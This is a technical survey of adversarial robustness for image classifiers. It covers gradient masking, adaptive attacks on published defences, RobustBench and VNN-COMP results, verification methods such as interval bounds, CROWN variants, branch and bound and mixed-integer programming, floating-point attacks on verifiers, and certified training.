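Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways a defence can cause masking and developed an attack technique for each. Rounding causes "shattered" gradients, which are missing or wrong. Random noise causes "stochastic" gradients, which differ from one run to the next, so attackers average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). Gradients can also vanish or explode, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) traces to defences that repeatedly feed the output of one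 network evaluation into the next. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box security without a proof, and found that seven relied on one of these effects.

Five results can reveal masking, because they could not occur if the attack were finding the worst image in the region:

- A black-box attack breaks more images than a white-box attack.
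- An attack with one step breaks more images than an attack with many.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger radius does not lower the accuracy, even though the larger region contains the smaller one.
- Some images survive when there is no limit on the change, although the attacker could simply replace the picture.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case of masking, so researchers were wrong to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. The paper deals mainly with defences that inject noise into the network.

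### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for the defence being tested. The attacker studies how the defence works, finds the part that stops standard attacks, and changes the loss, the gradient or the starting point to get around it.

By 2020, most papers on new defences included an adaptive attack, but the attempts were often half-hearted. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though their inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates part of the work by searching for good combinations of attacks. However, it builds them from the attacks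 already in AutoAttack, so it cannot produce the new loss or gradient trick that an unusual defence may require.

Because no fixed set of attacks suits every defence, RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each picture. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on the rest. They also accept stronger attacks from outside and list the lowest accuracy from any attack. RobustBench had 99 CIFAR-10 entries at radius 8/255 in April 2026, and later attacks had lowered the accuracy of four of them by more than half a percentage point.

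| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 random starts |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | APGD images made against the underlying network |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Both versions of APGD, with BPDA |
| MeanSparse on the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Both versions of APGD, with BPDA |

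A k-winners-take-all layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the network's behaviour nearby. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and more than 10 points of the drop came from Square Attack, which ran after the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient masking and ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, which reduced accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

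The neural ODE defence adds a block that moves the network's internal representation of a picture towards a stable state by following a differential equation. To bypass this block, the testers ran APGD on the underlying network alone and then gave the resulting images to the full defence. Its accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that RobustBench lists for the underlying network. The block therefore seems to have reduced robustness by more than two points, although it had appeared to add almost five.

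*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds an operation to a network that is already trained. If a feature (one of the network's intermediate values) is close to its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. Within this window around the average, the output is constant and the gradient is zero, as in the rounding example. The paper notes that the zero gradient would disrupt training, which is why the operation is added afterwards. It also chooses the window's width by looking for the highest robust accuracy, which can favour widths that hinder the attack without making the network more robust.

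MeanSparse's apparent gains disappeared when it was attacked with BPDA. The 2023 network has a robust accuracy of 71.07% without MeanSparse and 68.94% with it. The leading network has 73.71% without it and 73.10% with it.

Many of the other 95 entries are ordinary adversarially trained networks, for which AutoAttack appears reliable. Croce and colleagues found a difference of only 0.03 points between the best and second-best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network, which many teams have attacked. Most other entries have had far less scrutiny, so their figures may be unchanged only because no one has tried to lower them.

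### Noise, filters and regenerated images

Many defences try to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the classifier. They may blur the picture, add noise, compress it or rebuild it with another network. This can take much less computation than adversarial training, but the cleaning step often masks the gradient.

Adaptive attacks have usually exposed the problem. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) attacked a defence that classifies several transformed versions of each picture and combines the results, and found it less robust than expected. Combining weak cleaning steps does not necessarily make a strong defence, because an attacker who knows them all can look for a change that works against them together.

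Diffusion purification is a more elaborate version of the same idea. It adds enough noise to a picture to mask the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a robust accuracy of 71.29% for DiffPure, a purification defence from 2022.

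DiffPure's 71.29% comes from a weaker test than the standard one. Because DiffPure is random, its testers used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages gradients over several draws but runs only the two APGD attacks, leaving out FAB and Square Attack. The gradient also has to pass through many denoising steps, so purification combines two of the sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues described. The figure is best read as a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and it does not belong in the same ranking as the deterministic networks on RobustBench.

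Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, measured how much EoT's averaging matters. Their defence adds random noise to each pixel and then repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which smooths textures but keeps edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. They combined this defence with adversarial training on several WideResNets (WRN) and ran AutoAttack with and without EoT.

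| Network | No preprocessing | Preprocessing, AutoAttack | Preprocessing, AutoAttack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

For the smallest network, more than half of the apparent gain disappears when the attack averages over the noise. The effect is larger without adversarial training, where a small network with the same kind of preprocessing kept 36.5% accuracy under an ordinary gradient-based attack but 18.9% under one that used EoT.

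The paper claims that its largest network beats the previous best result by 0.6 points. This claim relies on the 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, which is the wrong test for a randomised defence. With EoT, the accuracy is 73.00%, below the 73.71% of the leading deterministic network. Some of the improvement over the same design without preprocessing remains, although the two versions of the largest network were trained on different numbers of images.

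Stalder and colleagues also wrote their own attack, which makes its changes on the filtered picture without the noise. It removed part of the defence's advantage at large radii, and they suspect that the filter had been masking the gradient. Because some advantage remained, they argue that the preprocessing also makes the classifier genuinely more robust. This is plausible, but the size of the benefit will stay uncertain until other teams have attacked the defence.

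### Ensemble everything everywhere

The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how convincing a failed defence can look. It gives the network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Many earlier defences had combined similar techniques and failed, but this one came with better evidence. It achieved a high but believable accuracy under AutoAttack, and when an attack aimed for a particular class, the changes it made to the picture looked to people like something from that class.

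This was worth taking seriously. If an attack can produce a recognisable object by following the gradient, the gradient must carry useful information, at least for large changes. Researchers had also seen recognisable objects emerge from attacks on networks that really were robust, whereas attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce what looks like noise.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) nevertheless found that gradient masking had affected the original tests and that the defence was much less robust than it had seemed. Its gradients were useful for large changes, but this did not guarantee that they were useful within the small region that the test covers. The paper cites ME-Net, an earlier defence that also produced meaningful-looking changes but had low robustness on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks. Meaningful-looking changes are therefore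 only weak evidence of robustness.

### A record claim from 2026

Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, nearly three percentage points above the RobustBench record, without training on attacked images. Their network is made of artificial oscillators, units that repeatedly adjust their states to one another. It first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then learns the labels. The oscillators start in random states, so the team used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences and averaged over 20 draws.

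Several of their checks look good. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100, so longer attacks found more adversarial examples. Accuracy under Square Attack was 81.81%, higher than the white-box result, as it should be if the gradients are informative.

In the transfer test, the team made adversarial images against a separate ResNet-50 and showed them to the oscillator network, whose accuracy fell to 70.59%. Although these images were made without knowledge of the defended network, they lowered its accuracy by six points more than the white-box attack did. On Mądry and colleagues' network, by contrast, transferred images did far less damage than the white-box attack. A black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box attack is one of the five signs of masking.

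The result to compare with the record is therefore at most 70.59%, about three points below it. Counting an image as robust only if it survives all the attacks could lower the figure further. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the accuracy, but their headline figure remains 76.63%.

Each oscillator in the main network has two dimensions. With four dimensions and the same training, clean accuracy rises from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. The paper suggests that two-dimensional oscillators hold one another in place and so resist an attacker's changes. But they may mainly make the gradient less useful to the attack. Testing the two-dimensional network on attack images made with the four-dimensional one would help distinguish between these explanations.

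### What an empirical figure means

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies only to the attacks tested, and only a proof can rule out a successful attack that nobody has tried. The figure becomes more credible as more people try to lower it and fail, especially if they design their attacks for that defence. A plain adversarially trained network needs less of this scrutiny than a defence with unusual components because it has fewer parts that could mask the gradient.

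A half-point lead on the leaderboard may not hold on another test set, even if the attacks are perfect. An accuracy near 74% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points as an estimate for new images of the same kind.

Researchers also disagree about whether the standard test measures the right thing. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at radius 8/255 are unrealistically strong. Simple detection programs and human observers could identify the attacked CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. Other attacks succeeded about as often and were much harder to detect. The paper also argues that results on such small images do not generalize to larger ones, where gradient-based attacks seem even easier to detect.

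AutoAttack tries only to change the label, not to avoid detection, so the argument about detection programs is weaker than it appears. A detector that someone relies on is part of the defence, and a white-box attacker would know about it and try to fool both the detector and the classifier. Testing a detector only with AutoAttack is therefore the same mistake as testing any other defence without an adaptive attack.

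The result for human observers is harder to dismiss. If people can tell that someone has altered an image, the usual description of these changes as too small to notice is not quite right for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The test is still useful because a classifier should not label a cat as a dog after a visible change that leaves it looking like a cat. This is a reason to value the benchmark more as a test of consistent classification than as a model of a realistic attack.

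Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and warn that a good score on the benchmark does not guarantee safety in use. They found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tend to have higher robust accuracy on variants of the dataset. But the images in those variants are just as small, so this finding does not answer the objection about resolution. A classifier for larger photographs still needs to be tested at its own resolution, even if it ranks highly on CIFAR-10.

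## Proving that no allowed change alters the label

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a radius, and a picture with its true label, and tries to prove that the network gives that label to every picture in the perturbation region. Each proof covers only the region around one picture, so measuring certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 means running the verifier on every test image that the network labels correctly.

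To prove that the label can't change, the verifier has to show that the smallest margin in the region is positive. With ten classes, it usually bounds nine differences, one between the true class's score and each of the other scores, and all nine must stay positive. Any picture an attack finds has a margin at least as large as the smallest one, so an attack can only give an upper bound on the smallest margin. The verifier computes a lower bound instead, and if that bound is above zero, it doesn't need the exact value.

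A verifier is sound if it never certifies a picture whose label an allowed change can alter. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an allowed version of the picture that gets the wrong label. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", and a complete one may do the same under a time limit. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful because its proofs are valid and it is usually much faster than a complete one.

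### Why the exact problem is hard

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

relu(z) = max(z, 0)

If we knew which ReLUs receive positive inputs, the network would reduce to a weighted sum, and the weights would give the worst picture directly. But the inputs can change sign within the region, and k ReLUs have up to 2^k combinations of signs.

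A cleverer method might avoid trying the combinations, but probably not in every case, because verification can encode problems known to be hard. One is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c". Every known method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, and a fast one would also make it possible to solve quickly a huge class of other problems, known as NP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks built from 3-SAT formulas. A slightly simplified version works as follows.

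Each input is a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "a or not-b or c", the network has the unit relu(b − a − c). When every input is 0 or 1, this unit equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values in between, the network also computes relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5) for each variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. The margin is the sum of these terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only where every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

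The region of radius 0.5 around the point where all inputs are 0.5 contains every assignment of 0s and 1s to the inputs. The smallest margin in that region is positive exactly when the 3-SAT formula encoded by the network has no solution. A program that could always verify networks quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, so exact verification is NP-hard even with a single layer of ReLUs.

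The result describes the worst case, and many real cases are easier. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 3-SAT problems, which had up to 100 variables. Three tools also settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Each of those networks has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 10^90 combinations of signs.

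### Interval bounds

A network with two pixel values is small enough to check by hand. Both values are 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, so each can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and their sum s lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The margin is

margin = 2 relu(s − 1) − relu(s) + 1.1

Since s is always positive here, relu(s) equals s. The margin is 1.1 − s when s is below 1 and s − 0.9 when s is above 1. Its smallest value is 0.1, at s = 1, so the picture is robust. The question is which methods can prove this without a graph, since drawing one is impossible for 3,072 pixel values.

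Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the network, layer by layer. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper bound. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

In the example, s − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so relu(s − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2, and relu(s) lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The lower bound on the margin is 2 × 0 − 1.2 + 1.1 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, the method has not proved that the label will stay the same, but there may still be no allowed change that alters it.

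The bound is too low because it combines relu(s − 1) = 0, which requires s to be at most 1, with relu(s) = 1.2, which requires s to be 1.2. No picture satisfies both. Each interval is correct, but combining them ignores that both units depend on the same s. In a deep network this happens at every layer.

IBP's advantage is its speed, since it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation, so it also serves as a training loss.

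Smaller boxes give tighter intervals. Cutting each pixel range in the example into eight equal parts makes 64 small boxes, and IBP gives a lower bound of at least 0.05 on every one, which completes the proof. For a CIFAR-10 image, eight parts per value would make about 10 to the power 2,774 boxes, so cutting up every pixel range works only for networks with few inputs. Agate, an early-stage tool in the 2026 competition, combined IBP with this kind of splitting and produced 254 proofs, all for networks with at most 100 inputs.

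### Linear bounds and their slopes

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves the connection between units. Suppose the input z of a ReLU can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Then for any slope a from 0 to 1:

a × z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

Researchers call a ReLU unstable if its input range crosses zero. Two lines bound its graph over that range. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. If the range does not cross zero, the ReLU is called stable and needs no approximation, because its graph is already a straight line.

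CROWN works backwards from the margin to the input. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a weighted sum of the pixel values that never exceeds the true margin in the region. The signs of the weights then identify the worst corner, as they do for a linear classifier. CROWN needs the range of every ReLU in advance, so it runs a similar backward calculation for each hidden layer, which takes most of the computation in a deep network.

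In the example, relu(s) is stable and equals s. The other ReLU is unstable and has a positive coefficient, so its lower line gives

margin ≥ 2a(s − 1) − s + 1.1

With slope 0, the right-hand side is 1.1 − s, which falls to −0.1 at s = 1.2. With slope 1, it is s − 0.9, which falls to −0.1 at s = 0.8. CROWN normally picks one of these two slopes by a fixed rule. Neither gives a proof here, so CROWN is no more useful than intervals in this example, although linear bounds are usually much tighter in larger networks.

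Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the best one. α-CROWN (alpha-CROWN) does this by gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes in small steps to raise the lower bound. In the example, the bound is 0.4a − 0.1 for slopes up to 0.5 and 0.3 − 0.4a for larger ones. It peaks at a = 0.5, where s cancels out and the bound is 0.1 for every picture in the region. This proves that the picture is robust. Any slope strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 is also enough, so the search can stop before reaching the best one.

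In a real network, every unstable ReLU has a slope, and α-CROWN adjusts the slopes used for the hidden layers together with those used for the final margin.

Some tools instead use zonotopes, which are shapes that record how the values of different units depend on shared inputs. The usual zonotope approximation bounds a ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u / (u − l). In the example this slope happens to be 0.5, so a zonotope gives the correct minimum without any search.

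For larger networks, choosing better slopes is often not enough. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, cite work suggesting that methods that approximate the network one layer at a time face an inherent barrier. Closing the remaining gap requires dividing the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, where its input is at most zero and where it is at least zero. In each case this ReLU is a straight line, so the bounds become tighter. If the lower bound for a case is positive, that case is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks another ReLU and splits again. The proof is complete when no cases remain. If the verifier finds a picture with a negative margin, it returns that picture as a counterexample.

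In the example, the natural place to split is s = 1, where relu(s − 1) starts to rise from zero. The margin is 1.1 − s for s up to 1, and s − 0.9 from there upwards. It is at least 0.1 in both cases, which proves that the picture is robust, and its exact minimum is 0.1, at s = 1.

The verifier has to make use of the condition that defines each case. If it minimised 1.1 − s over all the allowed pixel values, it would still consider s = 1.2 and get −0.1 again. β-CROWN (beta-CROWN) builds the condition into the bound by adding a term with a multiplier β that is zero or positive. When s is at most 1, the term β(s − 1) cannot be positive, so

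1.1 − s ≥ 1.1 − s + β(s − 1)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.1 for every s, so minimising it over the whole box keeps the effect of the split. For the other case, subtracting β(s − 1) from s − 0.9 has the same effect. β-CROWN adjusts these multipliers by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes. Graphics processors can do this for many cases at once.

In the worst case, each unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases, so 20 of them give about a million cases and 40 about a trillion. The method is practical only if most cases can be closed after a few splits. Rewriting a network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable makes the same statement harder to prove, even though the network's outputs stay the same. The program Relusplitter does this to create harder test problems.

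### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming hands the exact problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Some variables in such a problem may take any value in a range, while others must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a switch d that must be 0 or 1. In the example, y stands for relu(s − 1), and the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s − 1, y ≤ 0.2d, y ≤ s − 1 + 0.2(1 − d)

When d is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires s to be at most 1. When d is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal s − 1, and the first requires s to be at least 1. The optimiser minimises 2y − s + 1.1 and returns the minimum, 0.1, and a picture with that margin. If the minimum had been negative, the picture would have been an adversarial example.

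Optimisers usually begin by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This problem is much easier to solve, and its minimum is never higher than the original's. In the example, its minimum is already positive, at 0.1. In larger networks it is often negative, and the optimiser then fixes switches at 0 or 1 one at a time, which is again branch and bound. Tight ranges for the ReLUs make this faster, because a stable ReLU needs no switch. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound, therefore computes the ranges with α-CROWN first and uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

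### What current tools can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a statement to prove or refute, and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report eight teams and 16 sets of tasks in the regular track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The competition grew in 2026 to 13 tools and 24 sets, with 467 networks and 3,373 tasks in total.

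α,β-CROWN came first in 2026. It solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

These totals are weak evidence about image classifiers, since almost a third of the tasks involve two small networks that classify sentences using 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN's results on several sets of image tasks are more relevant.

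| Images and network | Weights | Time limit per task | Tasks | Proofs | Counter-examples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Road signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
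| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100.0% |

The last column does not measure certified accuracy. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer tasks, the organisers of each set removed images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify, so the remaining images are harder than average. A counterexample also counts as a solution, even though it shows that the classifier is not robust.

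Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all its tasks, though some of them let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, are much smaller and the radius is only 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 tasks unsolved. The road-sign networks reduce many of their internal values to −1 or 1, and no tool proved any of their tasks.

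SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, helps to measure what branch and bound adds. It runs PGD to look for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without any branch and bound. It solved 1,551 tasks but found only 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The two tools did about equally well on some sets, such as a set of malware classifiers where SuperSimple found 120 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 121. On the CIFAR-100 tasks, where the filtering had removed the easy cases, both tools found 33 counterexamples, but SuperSimple found no proofs and α,β-CROWN found 127.

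Time limits remain a problem even for networks trained to make proofs easier. For one new set of tasks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images. A wide seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 had the most timeouts, 1,433, which took more than 16 days of computation. Its certified accuracy was 60.28%, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% because the timeouts left 14.33% of the images undecided. Networks trained only on attacked images are even harder to verify, and De Palma notes that verifiers fail to certify them in a reasonable time.

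### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

The count includes both false proofs, which are dangerous to users, and counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check, which are mostly a nuisance. Agate's developer traced many of its errors to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox, by contrast, is unsound by design. It searches for high and low outputs and declares a statement true if none of those it finds violates it. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

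The organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it, or the other tool's proof stands. This rule cannot expose a false proof when no tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. The set had already excluded images that a strong PGD attack could break, so a false proof would be especially likely to go undetected. ACT's result may be correct, but it needs an independent check.

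Two sets of tasks in the competition address this problem. The 3-SAT networks have known answers, and SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. α,β-CROWN made its one error on SoundnessBench. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### When rounding breaks a proof

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In the common single-precision format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions.

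In the two-pixel example, the smallest margin is 0.1, which is much larger than the rounding errors. If the constant in the margin were 1.0000001 instead of 1.1, the smallest margin would be 0.0000001. The proof would still be correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding could make the computed margin negative for some allowed picture.

Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can find such cases deliberately. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and networks trained on attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They took a test image that MIPVerify certified and darkened it until reducing the brightness factor by less than one ten-millionth more would have made MIPVerify reject it. They then used MIPVerify to find the allowed picture with the smallest margin. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that picture and kept those that lowered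 the margin as the network actually computed it.

Jia and Rinard found pictures within the radius that the network mislabelled, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. They did this for five ways of computing the same network on ordinary and graphics processors, each of which needed its own search because it rounds differently. They also proved that essentially any network has images whose smallest margin is positive but arbitrarily small, so an attacker can always look for one.

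The attack is limited because the certified image is a darkened version of a test image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that the misclassified picture lies outside the certified region of the original. The paper also reports a rounding attack that works on unaltered test images, within their certified radius.

The danger is greater if the attacker also supplies the network, for example to a company that accepts networks from outsiders only if a verifier certifies them. Jia and Rinard constructed networks whose weights cause rounding errors large enough to make CROWN's result wrong. An attacker can build in such errors deliberately, so they are no longer rare accidents near the boundary.

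A verifier can account for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. Some verifiers already do this for simple ways of computing a network, and the developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. Faster ways of computing the same layers round differently and need their own analysis. Networks that compute with whole numbers avoid floating-point rounding. Requiring a margin slightly larger than zero helps against accidental errors, but it guarantees the result only if someone has proved that the rounding error stays below that margin.

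Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. Since 2026, the counterexample image must lie exactly within the allowed region, and a fixed version of the software recomputes the network's output. If that output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

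*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even a verifier with perfect arithmetic could not guarantee that a deployed network's label stays the same under every allowed change. The verifier would prove a statement about the ideal network, but the user runs a version whose additions may happen in a different order on each machine, or even from one run to the next. An attacker who designs the network can hide behaviour that appears only in the deployed version. A complete guarantee therefore has to cover the hardware and software that run the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one recent attempt to certify the network as a computer runs it.

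## Training a classifier so that the proof succeeds

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but can rarely be proved robust. Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 0% for such networks, based on only ten test images per network. De Palma ran a verifier on 500 images for each of several similar networks, with up to 600 seconds per image. It certified 1.2% of images on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. If the true rate were 17.4%, a sample of ten would contain no certified images about 15% of the time, so the figure of about 0% is much better supported for CIFAR-10 than for TinyImageNet.

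Certified training looks for weights that make the proof easier. The two-pixel network from the previous section shows what there is to gain. Its margin is 2 relu(s − 1) − relu(s) + 1.1, where s is the sum of the pixel values and lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest margin is 0.1, but interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound of −0.1, so the proof fails. A different network has exactly the same margin for every allowed picture:

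margin = relu(s − 1) + relu(1 − s) + 0.1

A ReLU never returns less than zero, so IBP gives a lower bound of 0.1 and the proof succeeds. The two networks differ only in their weights and classify every allowed picture identically.

### Training on the bound

The simplest method replaces each margin in the cross-entropy loss with its IBP lower bound:

IBP loss = log(1 + the sum, over all wrong classes, of exp(−lower bound on the margin over that class))

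This loss is never below the worst loss in the region, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause. The IBP loss is about 0.74 for the first two-pixel network and 0.64 for the second. The true worst loss is 0.64 for both, so moving from the first network to the second would not reduce the loss that adversarial training targets.

An IBP training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, much less than a multi-step attack. The difficulty is that the intervals start out far too wide. A weighted sum turns the half-widths of its inputs into

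half-width of the output = the sum, over all inputs, of |weight| × half-width of that input

If each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, the interval becomes ten times wider in one layer and a thousand times wider in three. Training therefore starts with weights scaled to keep this growth steady, and with a radius of zero. For CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 8/255, Melis and colleagues train for one epoch at radius zero, then raise it gradually over a 120-epoch warm-up, out of 240 epochs in total.

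On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a seven-layer network trained with IBP alone has a certified accuracy of 35.28%, but its clean accuracy is only 48.51%, compared with about 91% for the same design with ordinary training. This may be because the formula for the half-width adds up the absolute weights, so the loss penalises large weights even where their effects would cancel in every real picture. Researchers call this over-regularisation, meaning that the training restricts the network more than robustness requires and leaves it less able to tell the classes apart.

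### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

Tighter bounds penalise the network for fewer errors that cannot happen, which should reduce this problem, but in practice they usually produce worse networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same networks with five different bounds and certified each one with the bound used to train it. They measured tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

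| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity to weights | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% | Out of memory |

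hBox tracks weighted sums exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final scores. IBP, the loosest bound, gave the best result in five of the six combinations of dataset and network that the team tried.

hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. If training always found the best possible weights, hBox would do at least as well as IBP. Since it does worse, training with hBox must be finding worse weights.

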